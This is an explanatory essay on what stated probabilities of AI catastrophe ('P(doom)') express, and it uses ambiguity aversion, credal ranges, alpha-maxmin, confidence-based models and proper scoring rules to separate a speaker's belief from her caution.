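# Whether reported AI doom probabilities express belief or caution

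## What might a stated probability of AI doom express?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The earliest known use of the expression is a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about AI. Stated values range from below 0.01%, given by Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to 99.9% or higher, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

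Many of these numbers come from interviews, where speakers answer on the spot and decide for themselves what counts as doom. Researchers also run surveys that ask a large group of specialists one written question, and they publish an average. AI researchers who answered such a question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Organisers of forecasting tournaments write more detailed definitions and have participants debate their forecasts.

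Listeners usually take a stated probability of AI doom to show how strongly the speaker believes that catastrophe will come. It may also reflect how careful the speaker wants to be when she does not know what to believe. But two people might give different numbers for simpler reasons, which need to be considered first.

### Which doom, and by when?

The simplest reason people's stated probabilities of doom differ is that they have different events in mind. Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but spare a few thousand people can sincerely put the chance of extinction near zero. Another person would call the same future doom, and might also count a slow loss of human control in which nobody dies. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave roughly a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave only about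 20% for human extinction and about 20% for an AI takeover, two outcomes that partly overlap. An interviewer could therefore have reported either 20% or 50% from the same person at the same time.

Speakers also have different periods in mind, from the next five or ten years to the whole century. Some give the probability of disaster on the assumption that developers will build AI with general human-level abilities, which makes it higher than the overall probability. Others assume, without saying so, that governments will do no more than they do now. Speakers also differ in whether they report only their own judgement or take other people's into account. In June 2024, Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his all-things-considered view.

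Careful wording can remove most of these differences. The question in the 2023 survey, for instance, was about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within the next 100 years. But even if everyone agreed on one event and one deadline, their numbers could still differ for two separate reasons. Distinguishing those reasons requires a more exact idea of belief.

### Credences and credal ranges

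A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a single probability. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that an observer could measure it by watching what a person chooses. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, set out his method. The observer looks for a sure benefit that the person finds exactly as good as a gamble on some proposition R. If the gamble has a value of α to her when R is true and γ when R is false, and the sure benefit has a value of β, her credence in R is

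(β − γ) / (α − γ).

With a gamble worth 100 or nothing and a sure benefit worth 10, the credence is 10%. The method assumes that the person weights the value of each outcome only by her degree of belief in it. If caution also affects her choices, the formula will still produce a number, but that number will no longer measure only her belief.

The person may also have no single credence to measure. Some people give an interval when asked about AI catastrophe. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, gave 10–90% in 2023. A credal range, usually written [l, u], runs from the lowest to the highest probability that a person regards as reasonable. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) use the example of a forecast that puts the probability of rain tomorrow between 20% and 30%. They treat the width of the interval, here ten percentage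 points, as its degree of imprecision. An ordinary credence is then an interval of zero width.

A forecaster might have a credal range for AI catastrophe of 2% to 20%. The low end might come from the record of earlier technologies that people feared and then learned to manage, and the high end from arguments that developers will be unable to control systems more capable than themselves. She finds neither conclusive and has no rule for weighing one against the other, so her evidence doesn't require her to favor 7% over 13%.

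Her difficulty is ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probability is right. A fair coin involves chance but no ambiguity, since everyone knows that the probability of heads is one half. The modern use of the term goes back to 1961, when the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg listed some signs of ambiguity in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*: information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, people's expectations differ widely, and people express little confidence in their own estimates. He expected to find it in areas such as the results of research and development or the performance of a new president. AI catastrophe shows the same signs strongly, as the gap between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates suggests.

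### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known example in Ellsberg's paper shows how a choice can reflect caution rather than belief. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know. Before one ball is drawn at random, the player chooses first between bets I and II below, and then between III and IV.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
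|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. Ellsberg's own evidence was informal, drawn from hypothetical bets he put to colleagues and seminar audiences, but Machina and Siniscalchi note that experimenters have since confirmed the pattern. It looks harmless, since the player simply likes to know her chances. She has no reason to suspect that the urn favours yellow over black, and the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, a range whose midpoint is 1/3.

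An observer who tries to read her credences from her choices will nevertheless get into trouble. From her preference for bet I over bet II he infers that she thinks red more likely than black. Bets III and IV both pay if the ball is yellow, so they differ only over red and black, and from her preference for bet IV he infers that she thinks black more likely than red. In symbols, her choices would require

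p(red) > p(black) and p(red) + p(yellow) < p(black) + p(yellow),

and no probabilities satisfy both conditions.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the player finds the bet on black exactly as good as a bet with a known 25% chance of the same prize, and that the same is true of the bet on yellow. If these figures were credences, they and the 33.3% for red would add up to 100%, but they add up to 83.3%. The player knows that every ball is red, black or yellow, so the missing 16.7% does not reflect a belief that another colour might be drawn. She may well think that black and yellow each have a one-third chance, and take off about eight points when she bets on a chance she does not know. The 25% is a decision weight, the weight an outcome gets in a choice, which may combine belief with an attitude to uncertainty.

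Her caution concerns the probabilities rather than the prizes. All four bets have the same best result, $100, and the same worst result, nothing, so a player who looked only at the worst payoff would not care which bet she took. Although her view of the urn stays the same, the probability of black she acts on changes with the bet. She acts as if fewer than a third of the balls were black in bet II, where black would win her the prize, and as if more than a third were black in bet III, where black would lose it.

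This preference for known over unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg met a minority with the opposite preference and others who did not care either way. A little evidence does not remove the aversion. In a version with two urns, people still preferred an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture, even if they imagined having drawn a small, evenly split sample from the unknown urn. The aversion can also survive reflection. The majority's choices violate the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice was the leading one at the time. Some of the economists Ellsberg questioned kept to the axioms, but others, including Savage himself, saw the conflict, thought it over and stood by their choices.

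Ellsberg described the behaviour as a kind of conservatism in which people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, even though they do not expect the worst.

### A point in the range, chosen partly by attitude

The hypothesis about p(doom) extends this idea from bets to statements. It supposes that a person has a credal range [l, u] for AI catastrophe, with u greater than l. When asked for one number, she reports a point in the range that depends on both her evidence and her attitude to uncertainty.

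On this account, the forecaster with a range of 2% to 20% could defend giving at least three different numbers.

She could say "11%", the midpoint of her range. This treats the two ends alike, much as most people would put the chance of a black ball at one third. But a forecaster who leans towards neither end still has to decide what "the middle" means. Expressed as odds, her range runs from 1 to 49 up to 1 to 4, and the geometric mean of those odds is 1 to 14, or about 6.7%.

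A scientist who dreads raising a false alarm might say "2%" because she thinks one should not claim more danger than the evidence firmly supports.

Someone might put the probability of AI doom at 20% because she cannot rule it out and underestimating the risk might be an irreparable mistake. People who build bridges or license drugs often reason this way, and people who expect their answers to influence policy may well do the same.

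A brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives a similar set of three numbers, using a six-sided die. One side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. Someone asked for the probability of a star might go by the visible sides and answer 1/3. Asked how confident they can be that a star will come up, they might count only the star already seen and answer 1/6. Asked whether a star could come up, they might add the three unseen sides and answer 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due entirely to ignorance of the unseen sides, and CSET considers ignorance the dominant form of uncertainty in AI risk.

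The die's three answers belong to three differently worded questions, whereas the hypothesis is about people who hear the same question and answer differently because their attitudes differ. In practice, it is hard to tell whether people differ in their attitudes or in how they understand the question. A forecaster who takes "what is your p(doom)?" to mean "how bad could this be?" will say 20% without being any more cautious than one who gives a lower number.

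It also matters whether the forecaster has a best estimate within her range. Ellsberg assumed for the sake of argument that a person can always weigh the rival probabilities and arrive at a single composite estimate, while remaining unsure how far to trust it. If the forecaster has done this and arrived at 11%, then "20%" overstates her belief by nine percentage points. If she has no single estimate, "20%" does not misstate her belief in the same way, because it is one of many numbers compatible with what she thinks. A listener would be wrong to treat it as the only one.

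The urn by itself does not show that anyone reports p(doom) this way. Ellsberg's players chose between bets, and a player who avoids the bet on black can still answer "one third" when asked for the chance of a black ball. Her caution would then affect only her bet. The hypothesis requires that caution also change the stated number. That seems most likely when the speaker regards her answer as an action, such as advice or a warning, and less likely when she regards it as a description of her state of mind. Which of these is more common among people who talk about AI risk is an empirical question.

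Different reported probabilities may also reflect real disagreement. Suppose one forecaster says 2% and another says 20% about the same event and deadline. They may have different credences because they know different things or draw different conclusions from the same facts. If so, exchanging evidence and arguments should bring their numbers closer together, provided they persuade each other. But they may instead share a range of 2% to 20%, with one reporting the bottom and the other the top. They would then already agree about the evidence, and each could read and accept everything the other has read without changing their answer, unless it narrowed the range. If the hypothesis is right at all, most actual gaps between forecasters will combine differences in belief with differences in which part of the range they report, and the proportions cannot be worked out from the two numbers alone.

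## How does a cautious person turn a range of probabilities into one number?

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making choices with a range of probabilities. A person who follows one of them gives an event such as AI doom a definite weight, which depends on both her range and her caution. Because the rules are for making choices, applying them to p(doom) needs a separate justification.

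### Judging every option at its worst probability

Maxmin is the most cautious of these rules. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) uses it to explain why people would rather bet on Ellsberg's urn of 50 red and 50 black balls than on the one with an unknown mixture. On this account, a person who knows too little about the unknown urn to settle on one probability considers a set of them, and judges each bet by the one that gives it the lowest expected value. If the urn might be all red or all black, she values a bet on either color at zero.

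Gilboa and Schmeidler, who published the final version of their proof in 1989, derived the rule from assumptions about a person's preferences. The most distinctive assumption, which they call uncertainty aversion, concerns hedging. Suppose the player tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on red in the unknown urn. Her chance of winning is then one half, whatever the urn contains, so the coin has removed the ambiguity. Uncertainty aversion means that if she considers two bets equally good, she never considers a mixture of them worse than either one. Another assumption is that her preference between two options stays the same if she combines each of them, in the same proportion, with the same sure thing. Together with some standard conditions, such as consistent rankings, these assumptions imply that she chooses as if she had a set of probabilities and looked only at the minimum.

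Suppose the forecaster whose credal range for AI catastrophe is 2% to 20% is deciding whether to support an expensive safety measure. Doing nothing looks worst when catastrophe is most likely, so she evaluates that option using 20%. If someone offers her a prize that pays out in a catastrophe, the offer looks worst when catastrophe is least likely, so she evaluates it using 2%. Like Ellsberg's players, she is cautious about the probabilities, not the outcomes.

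### Averaging the worst and the best

Few people are as pessimistic as maxmin requires. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a milder rule in 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Under his rule, a person who cannot assign any probabilities scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, using weights she chooses.

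Hurwicz also showed why someone in that position might look only at the extremes. Suppose a person knows nothing about which of three cases is true. One option pays a prize in the first case only, and another pays the same prize in the second and third. The second option pays in more cases, but only if the second and third are counted separately. Neither option's payout differs between those two cases, so she could count them as one. Each option would then pay in one case out of two, and she would have no reason to prefer either. If she accepts that her preferences shouldn't depend on how finely she divides up the cases, she has to call the options equally good. With a few similar assumptions, Hurwicz proved that only the best and worst outcomes can affect her choice.

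The doom forecaster knows enough to rule out probabilities below 2% and above 20%. Alpha-maxmin adapts Hurwicz's idea to someone like her. She calculates an option's expected value at the worst and best probabilities in her range, then takes a weighted average of the two, with a pessimism weight α on the worst. Maxmin is the case where α is 1.

This rule is appealing because it separates belief from attitude. In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2002, final version 2004), Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci tried to base that separation on people's choices. A person unambiguously prefers one option to another if she keeps that preference when both are mixed with any third option, so that hedging makes no difference. This happens exactly when the first option is better under every probability in a certain set. A larger set means that she perceives more ambiguity. Her attitude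 is measured by where her valuation of an option falls between its worst and best values across the set. People with the same set can have different attitudes, and those among them who follow maxmin are the most averse to ambiguity.

An experiment by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky, which Ghirardato and colleagues describe, illustrates the difference. Ninety pedestrians in Berkeley, California, priced bets that paid $100 if they won. On average, they offered about $41 for bets on the temperature in San Francisco and about $25 for similar bets on Istanbul. The bets came in complementary pairs, so one of the two was bound to win. A belief that Istanbul is warm could make one bet in a pair less attractive, but it would make the other more attractive, so it couldn't explain a low price for both.

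Ghirardato and colleagues added a further assumption to get a single α that applies to every option. But Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) showed in *The α-MEU model* that when there are finitely many possible states of the world, the full set of assumptions allows only α = 0 or α = 1. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, later found different assumptions that support every value except exactly one half. An intermediate α can therefore have a coherent basis, though a person may not have the same α for every decision.

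### One range, two weights

Alpha-maxmin gives the same event different weights depending on whether it helps or harms the person. Suppose an option has two possible outcomes, a better one with value B and a worse one with value W.

Let her first consider a bet that gives her B if doom happens and W if it does not. (She could never collect on human extinction, so the example needs a catastrophe that leaves the prize worth having.) At a probability p of doom, the bet has an expected value of pB + (1 − p)W, which rises with p. The worst probability for her is l and the best is u, so she values the bet at

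α[lB + (1 − l)W] + (1 − α)[uB + (1 − u)W].

The terms in B show the weight she gives to doom:

αl + (1 − α)u.

If doom is instead a loss to guard against, she gets W when it happens and B when it does not. The expected value of doing nothing, pW + (1 − p)B, falls as p rises. Now u is the worst probability and l the best, and the weight on doom becomes

αu + (1 − α)l.

If a cautious person has a range of 2% to 20% and an α of 0.75, her weight for a precaution against the event is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 2% = 15.5%, so she would give up as many as 15.5 units of value to avoid a loss of 100. Her weight for a bet that the event will happen is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5%, so she would give up at most 6.5 units for a ticket that returns 100. Her evidence and her range are the same in both decisions.

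| Pessimism weight α | Weight on doom when she guards against it | Weight on doom when she would win a prize from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 15.5% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% |

The gap between the two weights is (2α − 1)(u − l), or nine percentage points when α is 0.75. It disappears if she has a single credence or weights the two ends equally. If she bets on both sides, her weights are 6.5% for a prize if there is doom and 100% − 15.5% = 84.5% for a prize if there is no doom. They add up to 91%, which is the same nine points short of 100%. The urn player's weights for the three colours fell short of 100% in the same way.

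Bose and Daripa (2016) point out in *Eliciting Ambiguous Beliefs Under α-Maxmin Preference* that her choices about a bet like the one on doom are indistinguishable from those of someone with one ordinary credence, in this case 6.5%. An observer who sees only that bet would naturally conclude that she believes the probability is 6.5%.

Even a pessimistic person may give a prize that depends on an unlikely event more weight than her best estimate would justify. *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2024) describes an urn with balls of ten colours in unknown proportions. If a player's range for any named colour runs from 0 to 100% and her α is 0.75, she gives that colour a weight of 25%. She would give it only 10% in an urn with equal numbers of each colour, so she prefers the unknown urn. Similarly, if the forecaster regards 4% as the most plausible figure in her range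 of 2% to 20%, both of her weights, 6.5% and 15.5%, are above her best estimate. A number above someone's best estimate is therefore not enough to show that she was guarding against disaster. It may be higher only because her range for an unlikely event extends further above her best estimate than below it.

### From a choice to an answer

The forecaster could buy protection as if doom had a 15.5% chance, bet as if it had a 6.5% chance, and still answer "11%" on a survey, because her answer gets her neither protection nor a prize.

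The theory applies more directly if she treats her answer as a warning that readers will act on. If the true probability turns out to be higher than she said, they will have done too little, and if it is lower, they will have wasted effort or stopped trusting her. Let each percentage point of understatement cost three units and each point of overstatement cost one. If she says r, the worst result of understating is a loss of 3(u − r), and the worst result of overstating is a loss of r − l. Raising r reduces one and increases the other, so she keeps the larger of them as small as possible by making them equal:

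3(20 − r) = r − 2, and therefore r = 15.5.

She arrives at the same figure that alpha-maxmin gave for precaution with α = 0.75. But here she considers only the worst case, and the 0.75 comes from treating understatement as three times as bad as overstatement. Someone who hears "15.5%" cannot tell whether the speaker is moderately pessimistic about unknown probabilities or very pessimistic and mostly worried about giving too weak a warning.

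If overstating is instead three times as bad as understating, the answer falls to 6.5%. A scientist who dreads raising a false alarm is in this position. For her, issuing a warning is like betting on doom, because she gains credit if catastrophe comes and loses reputation if it doesn't. The more cautious she is about this bet, the closer her number gets to 2%.

Ambiguity aversion alone therefore does not predict high values of p(doom). It can raise or lower the answer, depending on which mistake the speaker most wants to avoid. An engineer and a scientist could have the same range and be equally averse to ambiguity, yet one might say 15.5% and the other 6.5%. A group with equal numbers of each would average 11%, and their caution would show only in the spread of their answers.

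A researcher would need evidence that answers and choices vary together to justify reading an answer as a decision weight. Among people who have the same range of probabilities and see their answer as a warning, those whose choices show a stronger aversion to ambiguity should report higher numbers. The same person should also change her number when asked what policymakers should plan for instead of what she expects, even without new information. If neither happens, alpha-maxmin may still describe how people vote or spend money, but it won't explain their p(doom).

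Abdellaoui and colleagues provide some indirect support. In one of their experiments, participants saw samples of coloured chips from a bag and then made choices about the next chip. The researchers worked out each person's probability interval from those choices and also asked the person to state one. Across the group, the two kinds of interval were similar, although stated intervals tended to be wider when participants had plenty of information. So the range people describe seems related to the range they act on. But because participants stated intervals, the experiment doesn't show which point they would have chosen if allowed only one number, and bags of chips may be a poor guide to answers about human extinction.

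### When higher stakes widen the range

The calculations so far use a fixed range of 2% to 20%. In practice, a person might take the 20% seriously when deciding on national policy but disregard it in a friendly wager.

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin developed this idea in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982). They imagine a woman who has to bet on tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in one match and thinks they are equally good. In another match, she has heard that one player is far better than the other but doesn't know which. If pressed, she would give each player a 50% chance in both matches, but she has much better grounds for the figure in the first. Gärdenfors and Sahlin suggest that a person ranks the possible probabilities by how reliable her information about them is. She sets aside those that fall below a certain level and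 applies maxmin to the rest. That level depends on how much risk she is willing to take.

In *Confidence and Decision* (2013), Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, proposed a model in which the range of probabilities a person uses depends on the stakes. The person has a series of ranges, each inside the next, and is more confident in the wider ones. The doom forecaster might be fairly confident that the probability lies between 5% and 10%, more confident that it lies between 3% and 14%, and highly confident only that it lies between 2% and 20%. When little is at stake, she uses the narrowest range. As the stakes rise, she needs more confidence, so she uses a wider one. If she follows maxmin, the weight she gives doom then rises from 10% to 14% to 20% when she is deciding on precautions, but falls from 5% to 3% to 2% when she is considering a bet on doom.

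Her beliefs, represented by the whole series of ranges, stay the same whatever the stakes. The stakes affect only how much confidence she requires, and Hill treats that link as a matter of taste. Alpha-maxmin counts only the two ends of a range, a defect that Hill's model repairs. Alpha-maxmin gives 20% the same weight whether a forecaster finds nearly all the arguments for it weak or finds them strong, as long as she doesn't rule it out. In Hill's model, a poorly supported 20% affects her decision only when the stakes are high enough.

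The stakes here are how much depends on the decision, which can differ from how bad the event would be. A ten-dollar bet on an AI catastrophe is a low-stakes decision about a terrible event. The severity effect is people's tendency to give an event a higher probability because it would be worse, and it would raise the number even in that bet. Hill's model gives no reason to expect this. It does suggest that someone might give a lower number in casual conversation than in testimony to a parliament, provided she treats the testimony as a decision and mainly fears understating the risk.

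### What one number cannot reveal

Suppose a forecaster says "15.5%", and suppose a listener somehow knows that she is using the precaution formula. There is still one equation,

αu + (1 − α)l = 15.5%,

with three unknowns. A single credence of 15.5% satisfies it. So does a range of 2% to 20% with α = 0.75, or a range of 11% to 20% with her weight split equally between the ends. An optimist with α = 0 could have a range from 15.5% to 60% and give the same answer. These people disagree about how dangerous AI might be, and some of them are not cautious at all.

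A second number would help only partly. If the listener also learned that she would bet on doom as if its probability were 6.5%, he could average the two weights to find the midpoint of her range, 11%. He could also tell that α is above one half, which Abdellaoui and colleagues take to be typical. But he would have two equations for three unknowns, as Bose and Daripa note, because α and both ends of her range are unknown. Each row below produces weights of 15.5% for precaution and 6.5% for the bet.

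| Credal range | Pessimism weight α |
|---|---|
| 0% to 22% | about 0.70 |
| 2% to 20% | 0.75 |
| 6.5% to 15.5% | 1 |

A wide range with moderate pessimism has the same effect as a narrow range with extreme pessimism. This difficulty extends beyond questions about a single event. Hartmann gives an example in which the same complete set of preferences fits α = 5/8, α = 3/4 and α = 1, each with a different set of probabilities. An observer who knew every choice someone with these preferences would make about the events in question could not tell which description was right. Bose and Daripa address this by adding choices about events whose probability range the experimenter has fixed in advance, which reveal α on their own.

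Ghirardato and colleagues infer perceived ambiguity entirely from choices, and they acknowledge that someone who notices ambiguity but disregards it will look as if she saw none. A forecaster may sincerely say that she has no idea whether the chance is 2% or 20%, and then make every decision as if it were 11%. By their definition, her range is then just 11%, although her beliefs in the ordinary sense still span 2% to 20%.

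### Should a rational person have a range at all?

Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person has a single credence in every proposition, however poor her evidence. If he is right, the forecaster is wrong to have a range of 2% to 20% in the first place.

His argument uses a pair of bets on some proposition H. In bet A, she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. In bet B, she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone offers her A and then immediately B, and she knows in advance that both offers are coming. If she accepts both, she gains $5 whatever happens, so refusing both would be foolish. Suppose her range for H is 10% to 80%. At 80%, bet A has an expected value of −$5, and at 10%, bet B has an expected value of −$7.50. If she applies maxmin to each bet separately, she refuses both and gives up a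 guaranteed $5. A person with a single credence would never refuse both, because at any probability at least one of the bets has a positive expected value.

The obvious reply is that she should look ahead. Once she holds bet A, adding bet B turns a risky position into a sure gain of $5, so she can predict that she will accept B. Accepting A is therefore worth $5 to her and refusing it is worth nothing, so a maxmin chooser who reasons this way takes both bets. Elga anticipated such replies and objected that once someone has refused A, she faces the same possible gains and losses as someone who was only ever offered B. If that other person can rationally refuse B, it is hard to see why she can't. A defender of maxmin can accept this and answer that a person who looked ahead would not have refused A.

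Not everyone who believes in credal ranges can give this answer. Some looser rules let a person choose any option that looks best at some probability in her range, which can allow her to refuse A and then B. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014), Jake Chandler argued that Elga's requirement is too strong, and that at least one rule for imprecise credences, though not all, satisfies a slightly weaker version. Elga's bets therefore count against particular ways of choosing more than against having a range. People who follow maxmin can still have other problems over time. Ghirardato and colleagues accept that ambiguity can lead people to abandon plans they made before receiving new information.

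James Joyce's *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) argues for imprecise credences on the grounds that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence supports. A forecaster with a credence of exactly 11% must treat doom as less likely than an event with a known 12% chance and more likely than one with a known 10% chance. Her evidence may not justify either comparison. Elga's argument shows that a single credence makes it easier to choose consistently, but it doesn't show which credence she should adopt.

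Even if Elga is right about perfectly rational people, the caution hypothesis could still describe how actual people answer. It requires only that some forecasters have ranges of probabilities, and a person who replies "somewhere between 10% and 90%" is at least describing herself that way. Caution might even affect people who have a single credence. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* suggests that something like Hurwicz's rule might explain how people select their first credences, before they have any evidence. If attitudes to uncertainty influence that selection, a forecaster's number could partly reflect her caution even when she reports exactly what she believes.

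## Do scores and bets make people report what they believe?

Rewarding people for accuracy can give them a reason to report what they believe instead of a more cautious number. Forecasting tournaments do this with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a reward or a penalty. A rule is proper if a person with one credence can expect the best score by reporting it. That guarantee doesn't extend to people with a credal range. Rewards are also harder to use for AI doom, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or collect them.

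### A forecaster with one credence

The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a penalty, so lower is better. A forecaster who reports a probability r of AI catastrophe loses (1 − r)² if catastrophe comes and r² if it doesn't. If she believes that the probability is p, she expects to lose

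p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (1 − 2r)p + r².

The Brier score penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between her reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If her credence is p and she reports r, her expected loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero when r = p, so she should report her credence. If her credence is 10%, she expects to lose 0.09 by reporting 10% and 0.10 by reporting 20%.

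The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti came to prefer scoring to betting because a score involves no opponent. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) gives the example of a bookmaker who thinks 50% is a fair price for a bet but is confident that his customer thinks 75% is fair. The bookmaker will quote 70%, and the customer will overpay.

However, the reward for honesty is small when the event is unlikely. Someone who believes the probability is 1% but reports 5% adds only 0.0016 to her expected loss. If a completely wrong forecast costs $100, the exaggeration costs her 16 cents on average. A forecaster who wants to warn people could easily decide that the warning is worth the money.

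### A forecaster with a range

The forecaster with a credal range of 2% to 20% has no single expected loss to minimise, because the expected loss of each report depends on which probability in her range is used to calculate it.

| Report | Expected loss if the probability is 2% | Expected loss if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.192 |
| 11% | 0.028 | 0.168 |
| 20% | 0.052 | 0.160 |
| 30% | 0.098 | 0.170 |

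If she follows maxmin, she compares the larger loss in each row and picks the report where it is smallest. That report is 20%, with a worst-case loss of 0.160, compared with about 0.168 for the midpoint, 11%.

In the formula, the factor 1 − 2r is positive for any report below 50%, so her expected loss rises with p and the worst probability is u, the top of her range. She therefore minimises (1 − 2r)u + r², which gives r = u if u is below 50%. For reports above 50%, the factor is negative and the worst probability is l, the bottom of her range, so a maxmin forecaster whose range is 80% to 98% reports 80%. If her range is 30% to 70%, she can improve any report below 50% by raising it, because its worst case is 70%, and any report above 50% by lowering it, because its worst case is 30%. She therefore reports exactly 50%. In general, she reports the member of her range nearest to 50%.

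She moves towards 50% because a report of 50% loses 0.25 whether or not catastrophe comes, so ambiguity about the probability doesn't affect her expected loss. She stops at the edge of her range because going further would increase her expected loss under every probability she takes seriously.

The forecaster is being cautious about her score, and how bad doom would be doesn't affect her answer. A far more alarmed person, with a range of 80% to 98% for doom, reports 80%, the lowest number she considers reasonable. Asking about survival instead of doom doesn't change the result. The forecaster whose range for doom is 2% to 20% has a range of 80% to 98% for survival, and she reports an 80% chance of survival, which is still a 20% chance of doom.

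A forecaster with a pessimism weight α below 1 behaves similarly. If her whole range lies below 50%, her evaluation of a report below 50% is

α[(1 − 2r)u + r²] + (1 − α)[(1 − 2r)l + r²] = (1 − 2r)[αu + (1 − α)l] + r².

This has the same form as the expected loss of a person with a single credence p, with αu + (1 − α)l in place of p, so she reports that value. Reporting more than 50% would only increase her loss. With α = 0.75 she says "15.5%", which is also the weight she would give doom when deciding on a precaution. The two numbers match because a forecaster who reports less than 50% scores worse if doom happens, so doom is a loss to guard against in her score too. An organiser who used the Brier score to learn her beliefs would get her precautionary number instead. If she would have said "11%" without payment, the score would have moved her report away from the middle of her range.

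### How the choice of rule changes the answer

Other proper scoring rules lead people to report other numbers. Chambers (2008), in *Proper scoring rules for general decision models*, proved that a maxmin forecaster facing a proper rule always announces a number from her own range of probabilities, and that for every probability in that range, some proper rule makes her announce it.

An organiser could do this without meaning to. Suppose he pays people for improving on a benchmark forecast c, such as last year's average, so that each person receives the benchmark's Brier score minus her own. A person with one credence still reports it, since she can't affect the benchmark's score. But the expected payment for reporting r is now

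(r − c)(2p − r − c),

and it is zero at every p if she simply repeats the benchmark. Let the benchmark be 5%. If the forecaster with a range of 2% to 20% says "8%", she expects to lose money should the probability be 2%. If she says "3%", she expects to lose money should it be 20%. A maxmin forecaster therefore says "5%". Had the benchmark been 12%, she would have said "12%", with the same evidence and the same range. A milder pessimist with α = 0.75 would repeat any benchmark between 6.5% and 15.5%, which are the weights she gives doom in a bet and in a precaution.

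Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, found a formula for a person's best report that covers a much larger class of people, including some who don't think in probabilities at all. It requires only that a person prefers more money to less, has preferences without sudden jumps, and never considers a mixture of two payment schemes worse than both. Such a person has exactly one best report under any continuous, strictly proper rule. To find it, let V(p) be the amount an honest forecaster with credence p would expect to earn, and let G(p, V(p)) be the most satisfaction the person could get from any set of payments whose expected value, calculated with p, is at most V(p). Her best report is the p that makes G(p, V(p)) smallest.

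For someone who follows maxmin, this is the probability in her range with the lowest V. Chambers and colleagues credit this special case to Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid (2004). Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster with credence p expects to lose p(1 − p). That loss is greatest at 50%, so the general formula gives the same answer as the calculation above.

The formula also covers ordinary risk aversion, which can distort the report of a person who has a single credence. For example, if her credence is 10%, her utility from a payment of x is −exp(−x), and the largest possible penalty is one unit, her best report is about 17.5%. If the organiser divides all the payments by ten, it falls to about 10.7%. Chambers and colleagues proved that an organiser who knows an upper limit on people's risk aversion can make this kind of error as small as he likes by shrinking the payments. Shrinking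 the payments doesn't reduce the distortion from ambiguity aversion under maxmin, because scaling them all by the same factor doesn't move the lowest point of V within the range. If a forecaster with low stakes says "20%", an experimenter can therefore largely rule out risk aversion as the reason, but he can't rule out a range of 2% to 20%.

Contests can give forecasters a separate reason to misreport. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) analyses schemes that use proper scores to choose a winner. It shows that a scheme that rewards honesty when a forecaster treats her rivals' reports as fixed can still reward misreporting when she thinks those reports contain information about the outcome.

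### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest interval

Scoring a forecaster's range instead of a single number can let her avoid all penalties by answering "0 to 100%". This happens under a generous rule that judges her by the upper end if the event happens and by the lower end if it does not.

The organiser could penalise wide intervals by adding the interval's width to the squared error. The honest answer "2% to 20%" then loses 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82 if catastrophe comes and about 0.18 if it doesn't. The answer "20%" loses 0.64 and 0.04 respectively. The single number loses less in both cases, so the forecaster has no reason to mention her range. Seidenfeld and colleagues give a similar example in which an interval of 25% to 75% always loses 9/16 and a plain 50% always loses 1/4.

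They proved that no adjustment of this kind can succeed, because no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number as the score is strictly proper for intervals. Their proof compares a forecast's loss if the event happens with its loss if the event doesn't happen. Under any such rule, there are two intervals where the first does at least as well as the second in both cases. A person whose honest answer is the second interval then has no reason to prefer it.

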